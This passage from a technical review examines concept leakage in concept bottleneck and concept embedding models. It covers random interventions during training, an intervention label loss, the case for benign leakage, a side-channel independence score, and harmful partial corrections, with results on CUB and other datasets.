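where the gradient is an average over the steps that leave the output in place. With the usual $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$, the direct effect on the encoder is the same as raising $\lambda$ by a third, which is modest.

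The head changes too, because it has to predict the label from mixtures of true concepts and encoder outputs. But these mixtures are rarely close to a full set of true concepts. With 112 concepts, RandInt replaces 28 on average with their true values, and the chance that it replaces all 112 in one step is less than 1 in $10^{67}$.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that, for ordinary bottleneck models, RandInt made interventions slightly more effective on CUB with its complete concept set, but less effective on CelebA. CelebA is a set of face photographs, and the label depended on eight attributes, while the model had concepts for only six. They compare RandInt to dropout. When the concepts are incomplete, the head may learn to depend less on any single concept, so correcting one changes the prediction less.

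RandInt helped much more in concept embedding models, which it was designed for. In these models, replacing a predicted concept with its true value only selects one of the concept's two vectors, and the label loss still shapes that vector. So training isn't independent even at $p_{\text{int}} = 1$, and the vectors can still leak. On CUB, raising $p_{\text{int}}$ slightly lowered label accuracy, and the benefit for interventions levelled off at around $p_{\text{int}} = 0.25$.

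Recent papers still use the method. *V-CEM* (2025) applies it at 0.25 to both ordinary bottleneck models and its own, and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) uses it for concepts that have sub-concepts.

### A label loss on the true concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga proposes a more direct approach, which is to add a loss for the label prediction when all the concepts are true:

$$L_{\text{int}} = \sum L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)$$

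Here $g(x \mid C := c)$ stands for the encoder's output after an intervention on every concept. In an ordinary bottleneck model with soft outputs, this is simply $c$, so the whole objective is

$$\sum \big[\, L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda\, L_C(g(x), c) + \lambda_{\text{int}}\, L_Y(f(c), y) \,\big]$$

The last term, $L_{\text{int}}$, is the loss that independent training uses for its head. The solution of the full objective has a total loss no higher than that of any encoder paired with the head $f^*$ that minimises $L_{\text{int}}$. Its $L_{\text{int}}$ can therefore exceed the minimum by at most the pair's other losses divided by $\lambda_{\text{int}}$, which shrinks to zero as $\lambda_{\text{int}}$ grows. At infinite weight, the head is the one that independent training would produce.

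Espinosa Zarlenga describes independent models as this limit, but only the head is trained independently in it. The encoder doesn't appear in the last term, so it still trains on the first two, and the label loss reaches it through the head. In the example with hidden black wings, black wings count as evidence for species A in the independent head. The label loss would therefore push the encoder's output above 0.9 for species A and below 0.6 for species B. The encoder can still leak, but only in a form that a head trained on true concepts can use.

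The effect is different in a model with extra unlabelled outputs $z$, because the head then receives $(c, z)$ and $L_{\text{int}}$ also trains the part of the encoder that produces $z$. If the label loss is cross-entropy and the head is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach for a given encoder is

$$H(y \mid c, z) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; z \mid c)$$

$H(y \mid c)$ depends only on the data, so minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ means maximising what $z$ adds about the label once the true concepts are known. $L_{\text{int}}$ therefore rewards leakage, but only into $z$. Havasi and colleagues train their side channel in nearly the same way, but without the ordinary label loss.

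The extra loss requires only one more pass through the head, and adding it to a concept embedding model made training about 10% longer. It also seems to provide some of the benefit of random replacement (RandInt). RandInt improved interventions much less in the model from *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025), which already had a similar loss, than in the original concept embedding models.

Because $L_{\text{int}}$ trains the head on true concepts, it also tends to lower the intervention score $S_{int}$, however much the outputs leak.

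### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga uses this loss to argue that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. With an incomplete concept set, a model can match an end-to-end network only if the missing label information reaches the head some other way. He argues that concept sets are usually incomplete because annotation is expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. Concepts proposed by language models don't solve the problem, since models that use them still tend to be less accurate than end-to-end networks. He also cites user studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability.

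He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Both apply only if each concept's representation has a part that an intervention changes and a part that it leaves unchanged.

- Sufficiency: the parts that interventions leave alone contain all the information about the label that the input has and the concepts lack.
- Localization: whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label is in the part that an intervention on that concept changes.

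The calculation above shows that minimising $L_{\text{int}}$ promotes sufficiency. For localization, he offers only the hypothesis that training tends to find simple solutions. If the head receives a concept's true value, the simplest solution is to use that value and use the rest of the representation for whatever information is missing. Storing the concept again elsewhere would be more complicated.

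One experiment supports this. A network was trained on CUB without any concept loss, but one of its internal units was assigned to each of 22 concepts, and $L_{\text{int}}$ was applied to these units. The units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, and intervening on them improved label accuracy.

His main example is the leaky bird model with 22 concepts and 500 extra outputs. He trained it with $\lambda_{\text{int}} = 5$ and compared it with the independent soft model.

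| | Leaky model with $L_{\text{int}}$ | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept AUC | 0.937 | 0.939 |
| Shared top-five weights per species, compared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 (different seed) |

The leaky model's five largest weights could have fallen on any of 522 outputs, but on average more than four of them fell on the concepts that the independent model weights most. Without $L_{\text{int}}$, about half as many did. The leaky model also responded well to interventions, and after several corrections it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore concludes that if the independent model counts as interpretable, it is unclear why the leaky one should not.

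He found similar trends on four other tasks. On one of them, however, a version of AwA2 with only nine of the 85 concepts, ordinary joint models with soft outputs and $L_{\text{int}}$ were more accurate than independent models before any interventions, but their accuracy fell as he corrected concepts. These models can keep leaked information only in the outputs that corrections overwrite. The argument for allowing leakage is therefore strongest for models with extra outputs or vectors, but these no longer predict the label from named concepts alone.

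### Whether the concepts still explain the prediction

Critics of leakage object that a reader can't reconstruct a leaky model's prediction from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete concept set, and that a partial explanation is still useful.

This reply conflates why a bird belongs to its species with why the model predicted that species. With an incomplete concept set, no model can fully explain the former. But a reader who has the 22 concept values and the independent model's weights can work out exactly why it predicted a species, even when the prediction is wrong. With the leaky model, the reader also needs 500 unnamed numbers. The independent model's advantage is clearest with hard outputs, since soft values can contain information beyond the concepts they are named for.

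The similar scores don't resolve the objection either. Concept AUC depends only on the 22 named outputs, so it can stay the same however strongly the other 500 influence the prediction. The overlap of the largest weights can also miss this influence, because many small weights can add up. Suppose five concepts are independent coin flips (0 or 1) with a weight of 2 each, and the 500 extra outputs vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 and have a weight of 0.2 each. The part of a species' score that comes from the extra outputs then has a standard deviation of 4.5, compared with 2.2 for the part from the concepts, although none of the extra outputs has one of the five largest weights.

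The leaky and independent models give weight to similar concepts and predict them about equally well, so the concepts alone are unlikely to explain the accuracy gap. This suggests that the extra outputs have a large effect on accuracy.

A more direct test comes from *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025). Its Sidechannel Independence Score is the share of examples for which the prediction stays the same when the model loses access to its unnamed outputs:

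$$\mathrm{SIS} = P(y_x = \bar{y}_x)$$

where $y_x$ is the usual prediction and $\bar{y}_x$ the prediction without the side channel. With 2,000 independent test examples, the chance that the measured score is off by more than 0.05 is below 1 in 10,000. If removing the extra outputs lowered the leaky bird model's accuracy to the independent model's 47.6%, its predictions would have to change for at least 25.7% of birds, so its score could be at most 0.74.

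Espinosa Zarlenga is right that critics should say what result would prove them wrong, and they could use a score like this to do so. The score would not settle how much unexplained influence is acceptable. He also concedes that leakage can undermine interventions when the data change and can help the head learn spurious cues, though he regards such shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks. That other networks share the problem does not reduce the risk for a radiologist who uses the model at a new hospital.

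### Corrections that make predictions worse

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, examined whether localization and sufficiency make interventions safe. They call an intervention harmful if it raises the average label loss, and they proved that the harm can be arbitrarily large even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

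The proof uses a single concept $c$ and a hidden factor $u$, both fair coin flips. The label is a number, for example $y = c + 10u$. The encoder's concept prediction $\hat{c}$ is occasionally wrong, and its extra output $z$ is 1 if exactly one of $\hat{c}$ and $u$ is 1. The head can therefore recover $u$ by checking whether exactly one of $\hat{c}$ and $z$ is 1. In the following case, $c = 1$, $u = 0$, and the encoder wrongly predicts $\hat{c} = 0$.

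| | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Concept value the head receives | 0 | 1 |
| Extra output $z$ | 0 | 0 |
| Value of $u$ the head infers | 0 | 1 |
| Prediction | 0 | 11 |
| True label | 1 | 1 |

The correction fixes the concept but makes the head decode $z$ incorrectly, and the squared error rises from 1 to 100. If the encoder is wrong 1% of the time, correcting the concept for every example raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 of the 1 bit that $u$ contains. This shortfall shrinks as encoder errors become rarer, and replacing 10 with a larger number can make the increase in squared error arbitrarily large.

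The theorem shows that the conditions are not enough, but it doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a model. If $z$ were equal to $u$, the head would do just as well before the correction and make no errors after it, so $L_{\text{int}}$ would favour that encoding. The harm also appears only when the size of errors is measured. In this construction the prediction is wrong both before and after the correction, so accuracy doesn't change.

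The experiments address what happens in practice. Users seldom check every concept, so Verghese and colleagues distinguish harm after correcting all the concepts from harm after correcting only some. $L_{\text{int}}$ trains the head only for the case where every concept is true. They therefore add a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; \ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S)\big]$$

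Here $\ell_S$ is the label loss for an example after correcting the concepts in a set $S$, and $i$ is one more concept to correct. The training procedure samples $S$ and $i$ at random, so $i$ can be any correction from the first to the last. A stop-gradient keeps this loss from changing the concept outputs directly, so the loss acts on the head and the extra outputs.

They first trained 10,500 small models on synthetic data, with five known concepts and between two and 15 hidden ones. This let them test every order of correction. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. $L_{\text{int}}$ made correcting all five concepts beneficial on average, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ reduced the worst harm from partial corrections by up to 99.7%. On its own, $L_{\text{mono}}$ was less effective than $L_{\text{int}}$ at preventing harm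 after all five corrections.

The CUB experiment used 80 different sets of 50 concepts, drawn from the 312 annotated for each photograph. Each set was used to train three models with 32 extra outputs and to test 512 random orders of correction.

- With neither loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198.
- With $L_{\text{int}}$, correcting all 50 lowered it by 0.0019. But 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0054.
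- With both losses, 51.4% of the orders passed through a harmful state, and the worst partial harm averaged 0.0004.

Label accuracy hardly changed, at 77.9%, 78.2% and 78.1%. Harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the label unexplained.

The percentages look more alarming than the losses because an order counts as harmful if the average loss rises by more than 0.00000001 at any point. A rise of 0.0054 lowers the probability the model gives the right species by about 0.5% (as a geometric mean). However, these losses are averages over all the test images, so they can hide corrections that improve predictions for most birds but badly mislead the model about a few.

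$L_{\text{int}}$ also raised the mean squared error of the concept outputs from 0.141 to 0.156, and adding $L_{\text{mono}}$ lowered it only to 0.146. In these models, $L_{\text{int}}$ can affect the concept outputs only by changing the head. The error probably rose because training on true concepts gives the concepts larger weights in the head, which strengthens the label gradient on the concept outputs, as in the balance equation.

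Some of the harm from partial correction may not come from leakage. Verghese and colleagues correct one concept at a time, which can create combinations that don't occur in real birds, such as a bird with no wing colour. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this by correcting all the concepts in a group together, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The CUB comparison also leaves out random replacement, which trains the head on partly corrected concepts, unlike $L_{\text{int}}$.
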